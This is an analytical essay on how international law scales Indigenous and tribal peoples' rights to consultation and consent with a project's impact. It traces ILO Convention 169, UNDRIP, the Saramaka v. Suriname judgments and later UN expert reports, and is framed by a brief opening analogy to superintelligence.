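# Scaling consent to the size of a project: from Saramaka v. Suriname to superintelligence

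## Consultation and consent: the basic terms and the law up to 2007

International law gives Indigenous and tribal peoples a say over what governments and companies do on their land. Any project that affects a people requires consulting them beforehand, and one with a major impact also requires their consent. If larger projects need stronger agreement from those affected, what agreement would a technology that could alter the whole world need?

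Superintelligence is an AI system that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The term doesn't specify who would control such a system or for what purpose. Lawyers developed the consent rule for logging, mines and dams, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy, and a sound analogy depends on understanding what the rule requires and why.

### Consultation, consent and veto

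Consultation is a good-faith exchange with those a decision would affect, held before the decision and aimed at agreement, after which the state may decide alone. For example, if a government wants to build a gravel road through the valley of a people living along a river, it must bring the plan to them before deciding on it, listen, and try to reach agreement. The talks might move the route away from a burial ground, but if they fail, the government may still build the road.

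The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) examines complaints against states in the Americas. Under its *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples’ Rights over Their Ancestral Lands and Natural Resources*, a state that sets aside the results of a consultation must give the people it consulted objective and reasonable grounds. The Commission also found that, although the duty to consult remains the state's, many governments in the region had in practice left consultation to the company seeking the concession, which has a financial interest in the result.

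The other plan is a dam whose reservoir would flood the villages. For the dam, the government needs the people's free, prior and informed consent. This means they must agree without pressure, before the decision is made and with adequate information, and they may refuse. A veto is a stronger power to stop a decision by refusing, because nobody is entitled to overrule the refusal. Lawyers and governments dispute whether a consent requirement ever amounts to a veto, since most human rights can be limited for a serious enough public purpose.

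The fullest official account of "free", "prior" and "informed" came later, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council. In the Mechanism's account, "free" means that the people face no threats or other pressure, choose who speaks for them and help decide how the talks run. "Prior" means that the talks begin at the design stage and leave enough time for the people to reach decisions in their own way. "Informed" means that they have been told, in a language they understand, about a project's "nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope" and all the harm it could do.

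The experts also want consent to each relevant aspect of a project, with set times for reviewing and renewing it. For example, a people who agreed to test drilling at the dam site have not agreed to the reservoir. They may withhold consent temporarily because the process was poor, or propose a different project.

Consent belongs to the people as a whole, so one household can neither give nor refuse it for the rest. The Expert Mechanism acknowledges that a people's legitimate representatives can be hard to identify where colonial rule broke up its institutions or scattered its communities. To protect individuals, the IACHR says that all members must receive full and accurate information and have a real opportunity to take part. It adds that a single clan or band cannot act for everyone without a mandate from the others.

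### Who these peoples are, and why the law singles them out

The United Nations has never adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". In practice, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *International and Regional Consultation* (2024), the term covers people who identify themselves as Indigenous and whose community accepts them as members. Other factors include strong ties to a territory and a resolve to remain a distinct people. A study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), cited by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, put the world's Indigenous population at 476 million.

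ILO Convention 169 distinguishes indigenous peoples from tribal peoples. Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in a country or region at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of its present borders, and they keep at least some of their own institutions. Tribal peoples need not have this ancestry. They qualify if their social, cultural and economic conditions set them apart from the rest of the nation and their own customs, or special laws, govern their affairs at least in part. The Saramaka of Suriname, whose court case gave the graduated rule its best-known form, are a tribal people descended from Africans who escaped slavery.

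Indigenous peoples receive special protection partly for historical reasons. In *General Recommendation 23, Rights of indigenous peoples* (1997), the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination observed that Indigenous peoples had lost land and resources to colonists, commercial companies and state enterprises, and that the loss still endangered their cultures. The legal doctrines behind much of this dispossession rested on the idea that Indigenous people were inferior and could not own land. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples holds that a consent requirement helps to undo the lasting effects of those doctrines. Ordinary politics often fails to do so, because prejudice, missing identity documents and low participation in elections keep many Indigenous people out of public decisions.

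The experts' other ground is self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own future, which international lawyers developed during decolonisation. The experts also point to an older practice of agreement between nations. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (the Sioux), and the 1876 Treaty No. 6 between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations, both had consent clauses, though states often broke such treaties.

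Of these two grounds, self-determination is the better basis for extending consent beyond Indigenous and tribal peoples. The two human rights covenants of 1966 recognize it as a right of all peoples, whereas most of humanity cannot claim a history of racial dispossession. However, the covenants contain no general right to approve or refuse projects.

### ILO Convention 169 (1989)

Convention 169 deals with consultation mainly in article 6. Governments must consult Indigenous and tribal peoples, through their representative institutions, whenever they consider laws or administrative measures that may affect those peoples directly. They must do so in good faith and "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The ILO's Committee of Experts, which supervises how states apply the treaty, expects a genuine dialogue and a sincere wish to reach a common accord. Because agreement or consent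 is only the objective, a government that tries honestly to obtain it and fails has still complied with article 6.

Article 15(2) covers resources that the state owns, which in many countries include the oil and ore under a people's land, whoever owns the surface. Before exploring for or extracting these resources, or letting anyone else do so, the government must consult the people to find out whether the work would harm their interests, and how badly. The people are to share in the benefits wherever possible and to receive fair compensation for damage. But the article does not require their consent, even for a very large mine.

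Article 16 sets stricter terms for relocation. A state may move a people off its land only as an exceptional measure, and only with their free and informed consent. This is the strongest consent rule in the treaty, but a state that cannot obtain consent may still go ahead after following procedures set by national law, including public inquiries where appropriate, that give the people a chance to be effectively represented. The rule applies when people would lose their homes, whatever the size of the project. The river people could invoke it against the dam because their villages would be flooded, even if the dam were small.

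### The racial discrimination committee and the inter-American bodies

Eight years later, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination used much broader language. The Committee monitors compliance with the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, a 1965 treaty that does not mention Indigenous peoples. In General Recommendation 23, the Committee interpreted the treaty as covering them and called on states to ensure that "no decisions directly relating to their rights and interests" are made "without their informed consent".

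Read literally, that sentence covers the gravel road as well as the dam, because its only limit is the word "directly" and it sets no threshold of size or harm. It also makes consent a condition, whereas Convention 169 makes it an aim. The Committee also urged states to return land they had taken without free and informed consent or, where the facts make return impossible, to provide compensation, as far as possible in the form of other land.

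Human rights bodies in the Americas were reaching similar conclusions about land title. In 2002, the IACHR decided a complaint from Mary and Carrie Dann, two Western Shoshone sisters in a long dispute with the United States over ranch land in Nevada. It held that a state may change Indigenous title only by mutual consent, with the people fully aware of what they are giving up. In 2005, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required Paraguay to reach a consensus with an Indigenous community on any substitute land it offered them. Both rulings concerned who holds the land, and neither addressed what a government owes a people who would keep their title but have a mine built nearby.

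### The UN Declaration of 2007

The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (UNDRIP) on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Four of its articles matter most for projects and laws, and they use two different formulas.

Articles 10 and 29 prohibit certain acts without the people's free, prior and informed consent. Article 10 covers relocation, which also requires an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. Unlike Convention 169, it has no fallback procedure for relocation without consent. Article 29 requires states to take effective measures to prevent anyone from storing or disposing of hazardous materials on Indigenous land without the same consent.

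Articles 19 and 32 have softer wording. Under article 19, states "shall consult and cooperate in good faith" with Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32(2) uses nearly the same words for the approval of any project affecting their lands or resources, and mentions mining and water projects in particular.

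Suppose the government negotiates over the dam in good faith for two years and the people still refuse. It can argue that it has met its duty under article 32, because it consulted them in order to obtain their consent. That argument fails under article 10, because the reservoir would force people from their villages, which the article prohibits without their consent, however hard the government tried to obtain it.

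The drafting history favours the government's reading of article 32. The draft declaration that a UN sub-commission approved in 1994 would have obliged states to obtain consent to such laws and projects, but later negotiations replaced that duty with the good-faith formula. However, a government that has resolved to approve the dam, whatever the answer, is hardly consulting in order to obtain consent. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples interprets "consult and cooperate" as a right to influence the outcome, not only to be heard. The Declaration defines neither consultation nor consent, as the Environmental Law Institute points out, and much of the later argument comes from disagreement over these readings.

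### Which of these texts bind states

Only Convention 169 is a treaty with consultation and consent duties written into it, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* listed 24 parties in June 2026, 15 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, are not on the list.

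General Recommendation 23 is the Committee's reading of the racial discrimination convention. The convention binds its many parties, but the Committee's reading is authoritative guidance that a state can contest. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states. The Environmental Law Institute reports that commentators disagree about whether it restates customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law. Canada and the United States voted against the Declaration but later supported it. In its 2010 statement of support, the United States said the Declaration had "moral and political force" but no legal force.

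A state can give the Declaration more weight at home. Canada's Parliament passed an act in 2021 to implement it, but how much weight the Declaration now has there remains uncertain. In October 2026 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the Declaration does not automatically prevail over inconsistent Canadian law (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). The court upheld a regulator's approval of a nuclear waste site in Ontario. British Columbia's new Conservative government plans to repeal the province's own Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA). It has also asked the Supreme Court of Canada to delay hearing a case that depends partly on the act (Powless, 2026, *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring*). In that case, two First Nations had successfully challenged the province's online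 system for registering mineral claims.

UN experts cannot impose the standards either. The Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, writes reports that guide states but do not bind them. The Expert Mechanism's studies have the same status. By contrast, the Inter-American Court decides whether a state has breached the American Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind that state. The Environmental Law Institute lists 20 countries under the Court's jurisdiction, including Suriname but not Canada or the United States.

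The Court ruled on the Saramaka people's complaint in November 2007, eleven weeks after the Declaration was adopted. Suriname had not ratified Convention 169. The judges drew on both texts, but they enforced the right to property in article 21 of the American Convention, which Suriname had already accepted.

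## The Saramaka judgment of 2007 and its clarification in 2008

The right to property was an awkward basis for the Saramaka's claim because Surinamese law did not treat them as owners. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) reviews that law at length. The constitution made the state the owner of all natural resources. A 1982 land decree required officials to respect the villages and farm plots of Maroon peoples such as the Saramaka, unless this conflicted with the general interest. The general interest included any project in an approved development plan, so the decree did not protect the land from such projects.

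### The people, the forest and the concessions

The Saramaka are one of six Maroon groups in Suriname. Their ancestors escaped into the interior, founded their own communities and made a treaty with the Dutch crown in 1762. By 2007 they numbered between 25,000 and 34,000, in twelve clans that trace descent through the mother. They hunt, fish and farm throughout their territory and have sacred sites across it. Head Captain Wazen Eduards told the judges, "The forest is truly our entire life." Each clan divides its land among its families but may not sell any, because the territory ultimately belongs to the Saramaka as a whole.

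Between 1997 and 2004, Suriname granted at least four logging concessions and a number of mining concessions within this territory. Some went to foreign companies and some to individuals, including some Saramaka. Captain Cesar Adjako had applied for a concession, explaining that a new law barred people without one from selling wood they had cut, as the Saramaka had long done.

The Saramaka received nothing for the timber, and villagers described the damage the logging companies left behind. Silvi Adjako said the companies had blocked creeks, leaving standing water that made parts of the land useless. Hugo Jabini spoke of "a totally ruined forest" that was turning into a swamp and that animals would avoid. Robert Goodland, formerly the World Bank Group's chief environmental adviser, visited the area and called the work "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible".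 He and a mapping expert, Peter Poole, traced much of the harm to badly built bridges, which dammed the creeks the Saramaka relied on for drinking water, fish and watering their gardens. Both experts testified for the Saramaka, but Suriname had done no impact assessment that it could use to challenge their findings.

Rudy Strijk, a former district commissioner, told the Court that officials held consultations where there were sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. He said they had not consulted the Saramaka about the logging because nobody had reported any traditional sites in the logging areas. Poole's map showed that the Saramaka hunted, fished and gathered forest products across much of the same land, but Strijk did not mention these uses as grounds for consultation.

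The Association of Saramaka Authorities and twelve clan captains had complained to the IACHR in 2000, and the IACHR took the case to the Court in 2006. The Court considered logging and small-scale gold mining but not the much larger Afobaka dam, whose reservoir had displaced Saramaka villagers in the 1960s. The people's lawyers wanted the judges to rule on the dam's continuing effects and on the lack of consent. But the IACHR had mentioned the dam in only one sentence, as historical background, and the Court held that it could not consider claims about it.

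### From ownership to the survival limit

Suriname disputed that the Saramaka were a tribal people with a special claim to protection. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that they were not indigenous to the region, but gave them the protection it had already given Indigenous peoples because they governed themselves partly by their own customs and had the same close relationship with their territory. Suriname also raised the concern that special land laws would discriminate against the rest of the population. The Court answered that treating people differently is not necessarily discrimination when their situations differ.

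In earlier cases the Court had interpreted the right to property in article 21 to cover land that a community owns together. It had supported this interpretation with the laws of Nicaragua and Paraguay and, for Paraguay, with Convention 169. Suriname's law did not recognize communal property, and Suriname had not ratified Convention 169. The judges therefore relied on article 29(b) of the American Convention, which forbids them to interpret a right more narrowly than another treaty that binds the same state. Suriname had ratified both human rights covenants in 1977, and a UN committee had applied their shared article on self-determination to Indigenous peoples. The Court held that, in light of that article, the Saramaka may hold property according to their communal tradition.

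The Court thus used self-determination to help interpret the right to property. It did not derive a separate right to approve or refuse projects from self-determination, and it applied the argument only to peoples with a special tie to a territory. Extending the ruling to the public at large would require showing that self-determination supports such a right and that the argument also applies to people without such a tie.

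The parties also disagreed about who owned the resources on and under the land. The Saramaka claimed everything from the treetops to the deepest point underground, while Suriname claimed all of it for the state. The Court took a middle position, holding that article 21 protects the resources that a people has traditionally used and needs for the survival of its way of life. Timber qualified easily. The anthropologist Richard Price submitted a map on which the Saramaka had made hundreds of marks showing trees they used for canoes, roofs, cooking oil and other things. Gold did not qualify, because it had no traditional place in their culture or economy.

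Even so, Suriname had to consult the Saramaka about gold mining, because any mine would affect the waterways they depended on. The duty to consult arises from an activity's effects on protected resources, so the people need not own what the company extracts. This makes the rule easier to extend to other activities than its origin in property law would suggest.

Almost any mine or logging operation will affect some protected resource, but the Court refused to conclude that the state could therefore never grant a concession. Under article 21, the law may subordinate the use of property to "the interest of society". The Court allows such restrictions if a law already provides for them and if they are necessary, proportionate and aimed at a legitimate objective in a democratic society. To build the gravel road in the river people's valley, the government would need an existing law that permits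 it and a legitimate aim, such as access to a clinic. It would also have to show that the road must cross the valley and that the harm to the people is not excessive.

Paragraph 128 of the judgment adds a condition for Indigenous and tribal land. Even a restriction that passes the proportionality test is unlawful if it denies the people's survival as a people. A project's public benefit cannot justify violating this condition, because it applies in addition to the test.

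Survival here means that the people can continue their traditional way of life, with their own identity, social structure, economy, customs and beliefs. A project could therefore breach the limit without killing anyone, for instance by scattering the river people among distant towns where they could no longer live as a community. It is less clear how much damage would breach the limit. In support of the limit, the Court cited a 1994 UN Human Rights Committee decision about the effects of quarrying on Sami reindeer herders in Finland. As the Court summarized it, that decision allows development that restricts a minority culture as long as it "does not fully extinguish" the way of life. Under that standard, a state could do very serious damage and stay within the law. The Court's own description of survival is more protective, since a project that destroyed a people's economy could breach the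 limit even if their language and beliefs remained intact.

### What every project requires

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out three safeguards in paragraph 129 to keep concessions from endangering Saramaka survival. The state must ensure that the Saramaka people participate effectively in decisions about a project, guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent and technically capable experts assess the environmental and social impact before it grants any concession. The safeguards apply to every "development or investment plan", which the Court defined as any proposed activity that may affect the integrity of the territory's lands and natural resources. The gravel road would probably meet that definition.

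The Court based benefit-sharing on the property owner's right to compensation. A state that takes land outright must pay for it, and the judges reasoned that compensation is also due when a people keeps its land but can no longer use it normally. For the Saramaka, just compensation meant a share of what others earned from that restriction.

Participation always requires the state to consult the people in good faith and with the aim of reaching agreement, as in Convention 169. Under paragraph 133, the state must also begin consulting early in the plan, before it needs the community's approval, and exchange information with the people throughout. It must make sure they know the risks, including those to health and the environment.

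Strijk's practice failed because officials decided in advance which places mattered to the Saramaka and consulted them only about those. The Court removed that step. It said the state must always consult the Saramaka about projects on their land, and that the only question is whether it must also obtain their consent.

### Why the Court required consent for large projects

The case is best known for paragraph 134, which requires the state to consult the Saramaka people and also obtain their free, prior and informed consent, according to their customs and traditions, for large-scale development or investment projects that would have a major impact within their territory. This went further than the good-faith requirement in article 32 of the UN Declaration, which the judges had quoted three paragraphs earlier.

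The Court drew mainly on *The impact of large scale or major development projects* (2003), a report by Rodolfo Stavenhagen, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples. The report concentrated on large dams, with cases from Costa Rica, Chile, Colombia, India and the Philippines. Stavenhagen found that the effect of major projects on Indigenous peoples was sometimes beneficial, very often devastating and "never negligible". The judges quoted his list of the main harms, which included loss of land, eviction, pollution, the breakdown of communities, lasting damage to health and, in some cases, violence. They also quoted his conclusion that free, prior and informed consent is "essential" for major development projects.

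Scale should matter because, as the Court said in a sentence taken from Stavenhagen, large projects bring social and economic changes that the authorities promoting them often do not understand, let alone foresee. If planners cannot predict what a project will do to a people, their assurance that the benefits outweigh the harm is worth little, and there is a stronger case for letting those who bear the risk decide. The same uncertainty makes consent harder to obtain properly, because nobody can inform a people about unforeseen dangers.

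The Court judged whether a project was major by its effect on the territory, rather than adopting Stavenhagen's definition, which sorts projects by kind. He included investment in a region's infrastructure, long-term changes in how people use and own land, and the large-scale extraction of resources, along with factories, ports, tourist developments and military bases, so a small beach resort could count as a major project. The Court also did not take up a broader recommendation near the end of his report, where he called consent "a necessary precondition" for development projects in Indigenous areas, without limiting this to major ones.

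The legal support for Stavenhagen's conclusion was mixed. He wrote that Convention 169 clearly set out a right to consent, but the passage he quoted requires consultation. He also relied on the stricter 1994 draft of the UN Declaration, which negotiators had softened by the time the Court ruled. His examples from national law were stronger. An Australian statute of 1976 in effect allowed Aboriginal landowners in the Northern Territory to veto mining for five years, and a Philippine law of 1997 required developers to obtain consent for certain activities, including the exploitation of natural resources.

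The Court added that other international bodies also considered consent necessary for large projects in some circumstances. It cited observations on Ecuador by the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. The Committee said that merely consulting communities about the extraction of underground resources fell short of its standards, but it recommended that their prior informed consent "be sought", and a government can seek consent without getting it.

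The judges gave most weight to Suriname's own argument that the level of consultation required was "obviously a function of the nature and content of the rights" at stake. The Court agreed and took this as support for requiring consent in the most serious cases. Suriname had conceded less than that, since a government can accept that serious cases call for more consultation without accepting that it ever needs permission. But its statement did settle that the participation owed depends on how a project affects people's rights, and that the project's cost and physical size matter only as signs of that effect.

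None of these sources obliged the Court to require consent. The survival limit justifies the requirement better. A project that transforms much of a territory may end a people's way of life, and somebody has to judge beforehand whether it will. The people know better than a ministry what their way of life depends on, and the state has an interest in the revenue. Their consent doesn't prove that they would survive the project as a people, but it is better evidence of that than the state's opinion.

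### Where the threshold lies

The judgment sets no threshold for consent in hectares, money or displaced households, and the judges worded the threshold in more than one way. Paragraph 134 requires consent for large-scale projects that "would have a major impact within Saramaka territory". Paragraph 137 requires it for major plans that "may have a profound impact" on the people's property rights "to a large part of their territory".

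Paragraph 137 requires more serious harm than paragraph 134, since the harm must be profound and affect a large part of the territory, but the harm only has to be possible. Suppose a mine is certain to ruin a tenth of the river people's land. They could refuse it under paragraph 134, because that is a major impact within their territory, but a tenth is hardly the "large part" that paragraph 137 requires. Now suppose a company wants to build a waste reservoir upstream, with a small chance that it will burst and poison the whole valley. Paragraph 137 fits this case better, because under paragraph 134 the company can reply that the reservoir probably won't have a major impact. The choice between "would" and "may" therefore matters most for projects whose harm is unlikely but could be enormous.

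Suriname asked the Court in March 2008 to interpret the judgment. The Saramaka's lawyers described the government's position in their *Response of the Victims’ Representatives* (2008). Suriname understood that it could not grant a concession that would deny the Saramaka's survival, but could grant one with only minor effects. That account omits concessions whose effects fall between these extremes, which is where the consent rule applies. The lawyers also complained that all but one of the government's questions concerned how it could restrict Saramaka rights. Suriname feared that an unbalanced reading of the judgment would obstruct the country's development.

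The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied on 12 August 2008 in *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2008). In paragraph 17, the judges explained that the state may need consent "depending upon the level of impact" of the proposed activity. They then restated the rule that the state must obtain consent when large-scale projects "could affect the integrity" of the people's lands and natural resources.

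Taken literally, this is the lowest threshold of the three. It requires neither a major nor a profound impact, and "could" is as undemanding as "may". It also closely follows the 2007 judgment's definition of a development or investment plan, which covers any activity that may affect the integrity of the land. Every plan that requires consultation meets that test, so only the words "large-scale" would separate consultation from consent.

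The judges probably did not mean to go so far. They cited paragraphs of the 2007 judgment as the basis for the restatement, and they acknowledged elsewhere in the ruling that a request for interpretation cannot change a judgment. The three versions are best read together, with the seriousness of the impact as the main test, though lawyers on either side can still quote a sentence that helps their case. It is also unclear whether a physically small project, such as a mine that leaks cyanide into the only river, can ever require consent, since all the versions refer to large-scale or major projects.

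Suriname had also asked whether it should consult all the captains together, individual captains or the paramount chief. The Court answered that it had deliberately left this open, because the Saramaka must choose who represents them in each consultation (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam*, 2008, Spanish text, paras. 18 and 19). After a consultation, the Saramaka are to tell the state what they decided and why. The Court did not say that the state may reject a refusal if it finds the reasons weak.

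### Cumulative impact and acceptable impact

The 2007 judgment had said little about impact assessments beyond who should carry them out and when. In 2008 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights added that they must meet international standards and respect the Saramaka people's culture. The assessments are meant to measure the likely damage and inform the people of it, so experts have to finish them before the state grants the concession.

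In paragraph 41 the Court also told assessors to consider the cumulative impact of existing and proposed projects. If a government grants ten logging concessions along the same river over ten years, each covering 4 per cent of a people's territory, companies will end up logging 40 per cent of the land, and the animals may have left much of the rest. An assessor who looks only at the tenth concession will miss most of the harm, and a government could stay below any threshold by dividing a large project into small ones.

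The Court linked this rule to the survival limit by saying that the assessment should show whether projects, alone or together, could endanger the people's survival. It did not say that several small concessions can add up to one large-scale project that requires consent. But the better view is that cumulative impact also counts toward the consent requirement, because the level of participation depends on the level of impact. It would be odd to consider cumulative harm when assessing a threat to survival but ignore it when deciding whether consent is required.

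Suriname asked how much impact was acceptable. The judges set no general level in paragraph 42, because the answer may differ from case to case. Their guiding principle is that the impact must not deny the Saramaka's ability to survive as a tribal people, and they emphasised that survival "signifies much more than physical survival". A project can therefore be unacceptable even if it puts nobody's life at risk. This principle gave the government little guidance on projects that would do severe damage but leave the people's way of life intact. For those, the state must look to the consent rule and the ordinary requirements of necessity and proportionality.

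### Three levels of protection

The two judgments together contain three levels of protection, although the Court never set them out as a list.

| Level | When it applies | What the state must do | If the people refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any activity that may affect the integrity of the people's land or resources | Consult in good faith, share the benefits and have the impact assessed beforehand | The state may go ahead if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate and has a legitimate aim |
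| Consent | Large-scale projects with a major impact within the territory | Do all of this and also obtain free, prior and informed consent | The state has not met its duty to obtain consent |
| Survival limit | Any restriction that would deny the people's survival as a people | Refrain from imposing it | The state may not go ahead, whatever the public benefit |

The gravel road belongs in the top row of the table. The dam belongs at least in the row below, and the survival limit rules it out if losing the valley would end the river people's way of life.

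The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not discuss what happens if a people agrees to a project that would end its own way of life. Under paragraph 128, the state may restrict property only when this does not deny the people's survival, with no exception for consent. But a people that freely gives up its land may not be subject to a restriction, and self-determination includes the freedom to choose a different future. The Court wrote the limit to stop governments from destroying a people, and its reasoning offers little guidance on whether the limit also binds the people themselves.

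A sentence in paragraph 158, part of the Court's summary, fits poorly with the three levels. It allows the state to grant concessions only with safeguards to ensure that they "do not significantly affect" traditional Saramaka lands and resources. If that were a strict condition, no project with a major impact would be lawful, and the consent requirement in paragraph 134 would have nothing to apply to. The orders at the end of the judgment require only safeguards to "minimize the damaging effects" of projects. The sentence in paragraph 158 is best read as loose drafting, since the 2008 ruling made survival the test of acceptable impact.

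### Whether the decision depended on the consent rule

Suriname would have lost the case even without a consent rule. It had granted the logging and gold concessions without proper consultation, a prior impact assessment or a share of the benefits for the Saramaka people, all of which are required even for small projects. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised in paragraph 156 that no large-scale mining had taken place on Saramaka land, and it never decided whether the logging had been extensive enough to require consent. The Afobaka dam might have been a test of the rule, but the judges had excluded it from the case.

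The compensation also rested on grounds other than consent. The Court awarded 75,000 US dollars for material damage, noting that companies had taken valuable timber without consultation or payment. It ordered Suriname to put another 600,000 dollars into a development fund to compensate for the harm to the Saramaka's spiritual ties with the land and the distress of their long legal struggle.

Common-law lawyers would call the consent rule obiter dictum, a statement that a court did not need in order to decide the case. Later judges may find such a statement persuasive but are free to depart from it. They also have reason for caution, because the court did not have to test it against facts. In *Saramaka*, nobody had to argue over whether a particular mine was large enough to require consent, or what should happen if the people refused a project whose electricity the country badly needed.

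That description fits the finding that Suriname broke the law, but not the orders, which the judges adopted unanimously and which bind Suriname. The state had to pass laws or take other measures to recognise the Saramaka's right to be consulted "or when necessary, the right to give or withhold" their consent to projects that may affect their territory. A law that provided only for consultation would not comply. The Court therefore needed the consent rule to decide what Suriname had to do next, though not to find that it had broken the law. However, the words "when necessary" leave the government and legislature to apply a threshold that the Court itself had not applied to any project.

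Another order required consent immediately and had no size threshold. The Court gave Suriname three years to mark out the territory and grant the Saramaka collective title to it. Until Suriname did so, it could not do or permit anything that would affect the existence, value, use or enjoyment of the land without the people's free, informed and prior consent. Even a gravel road would have required consent. This rule protected land whose ownership the state had yet to recognise, so it is little guide to how consent should vary with the size of a project. The rule lasted longer than the three years allowed. Rivera Juaristi's *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2012) reports that Suriname still had not granted the title when the Court issued an order on compliance on 23 November 2011.

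## How United Nations experts redrew the scale, 2009 to 2026

The Saramaka judgment bound only Suriname, so governments elsewhere could treat it as irrelevant to them. UN experts had to work out what the consent rule meant for other countries. James Anaya, an American law professor who succeeded Stavenhagen as Special Rapporteur in May 2008, did most of this work in three reports between 2009 and 2013.

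### Effects that other people do not feel

Article 19 of the UN Declaration covers any law or administrative measure that "may affect" Indigenous peoples. Read literally, it would require a government to hold special consultations over a fuel tax, since Indigenous drivers pay it too. Anaya (2009), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the situation of human rights*, called this reading unrealistic because almost every state decision affects Indigenous people along with the rest of the population. He held that the special duty to consult applies when a decision may affect them "in ways not felt by others in society".

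Under this test, the fuel tax would not normally require consultation. A national fishing law that banned the nets the river people have always used would require it, even if the ban applied to everyone. The state would have to consult them even if they had no recognised legal right to the fishery. Some governments had argued that they had to consult about dams and mines only on land that national law already classed as Indigenous. Anaya rejected this because a state could then escape the duty by refusing to recognise anyone's land.

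He thought that states should make most decisions through ordinary democratic processes, often with a chance for public comment. Indigenous peoples need a special procedure because ordinary politics rarely protects interests that grow out of their distinct cultures and histories. But he also derived the duty from self-determination, popular sovereignty and "government by consent", principles that any population can invoke. His report therefore supports extending the rule to other populations because its principles are general, but it also supports the opposing side because harms that everybody shares don't trigger the duty.

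Newman (2012), in the draft conference paper *Consultation and the International Legal Status of Indigenous Communities*, pointed out a flaw in the wording of the trigger. In many African and Asian countries, a dam might harm both an Indigenous people and a neighbouring minority that lives off the same river but that the state doesn't regard as Indigenous. If officials applied the phrase literally, the duty would disappear because others feel the effect too. Newman wanted them to interpret it in light of its purpose. Anaya's own conclusions support this, because he compared Indigenous peoples with "the State's general population", of which a neighbouring minority is only a small part. The Indigenous people would then keep their right to special consultation, though the neighbouring minority would still have none under this test.

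Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, an Igorot leader from the Philippines who was Special Rapporteur from 2014 to 2020, saw a tendency among officials to consult only about measures with a "direct impact", such as projects located on Indigenous land. In her *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples* (2020), she objected that this ignored peoples living nearby. She kept Anaya's condition but wanted states to apply it flexibly.

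### A presumption that can harden

*Saramaka* requires a state to obtain consent for a large-scale project that would have a major impact. Anaya replaced this single threshold with a gradual scale. He wrote that consent is the aim of every consultation, but the importance of achieving it varies with the circumstances and the interests involved. A "significant, direct impact" on a people's lives or territories creates a strong presumption that the measure should not go ahead without their consent. In certain contexts the presumption "may harden into a prohibition". He gave the Declaration's rules on relocation and toxic waste as examples, and mentioned the *Saramaka* rule "in the same vein".

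Anaya's rule is easier to trigger than the Court's but has weaker consequences. A small mine that leaks cyanide into the river that is a people's only source of water is hard to fit under a rule for large-scale projects, but its impact is plainly significant and direct. But Anaya's rule creates only a presumption, which a government can try to rebut, and in 2009 he did not explain what would be enough to do so.

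Other passages in the report favoured governments more clearly. Anaya wrote that Indigenous peoples have no general "veto power" and no right to impose their will on a state that is acting legitimately and faithfully in the public interest. He asked them to avoid inflexible positions on measures with a legitimate public purpose. Newman saw this as a partial retreat from Anaya's academic work, which had favoured a wider consent requirement, and suggested that Anaya may have been trying to make the Declaration more acceptable to states.

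In its 2018 study, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples strengthened the presumption. It wrote that if a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact, "then consent is required", citing the paragraph in which Anaya had written only of a strong presumption. The experts did not explain the change. Its practical effect is smaller than it looks, because they also allowed states to override a refusal in exceptional cases. But a government now has to defend an exception to a rule, which is harder than arguing that the rule never applied.

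### Rights before size

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples*, Anaya (2012) argued that the debate over consultation and consent was obscuring the more important question of what the two are supposed to protect. He argued that neither is "an end in itself" or a free-standing right, and that both safeguard other rights, including property, culture, religion, health and a people's right to set its own priorities for development. Impact assessments, compensation and measures to reduce harm protect the same rights, so the state's duties do not end when it obtains consent.

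This changes the order in which a government should proceed. It has to find out which of the river people's rights the gravel road would affect, and how badly, before it asks whether they must consent to the road. Officials can then also work out whom to consult, namely the holders of those rights, and what the talks have to cover. Any consent the people give is to particular impacts on particular terms.

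Anaya held that a state must obtain consent when the rights at stake are essential to a people's survival as a distinct people and the foreseen impact on them is significant. He argued that rights over customary land and resources are generally understood to be necessary for that survival, so consent is presumptively required for the parts of any extractive project that take place on such land. It is also presumptively required where a project directly affects sacred places or resources that matter to the people's survival, even when the project takes place outside that land.

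Suppose the government has two possible routes for the gravel road, both three kilometres long and similar in cost. One crosses scrubland that nobody uses, and the other goes through the burial ground. Anaya was writing about mines and oil wells, but his reasoning also applies here. The government would need consent for the route through the burial ground, but probably not for the other.

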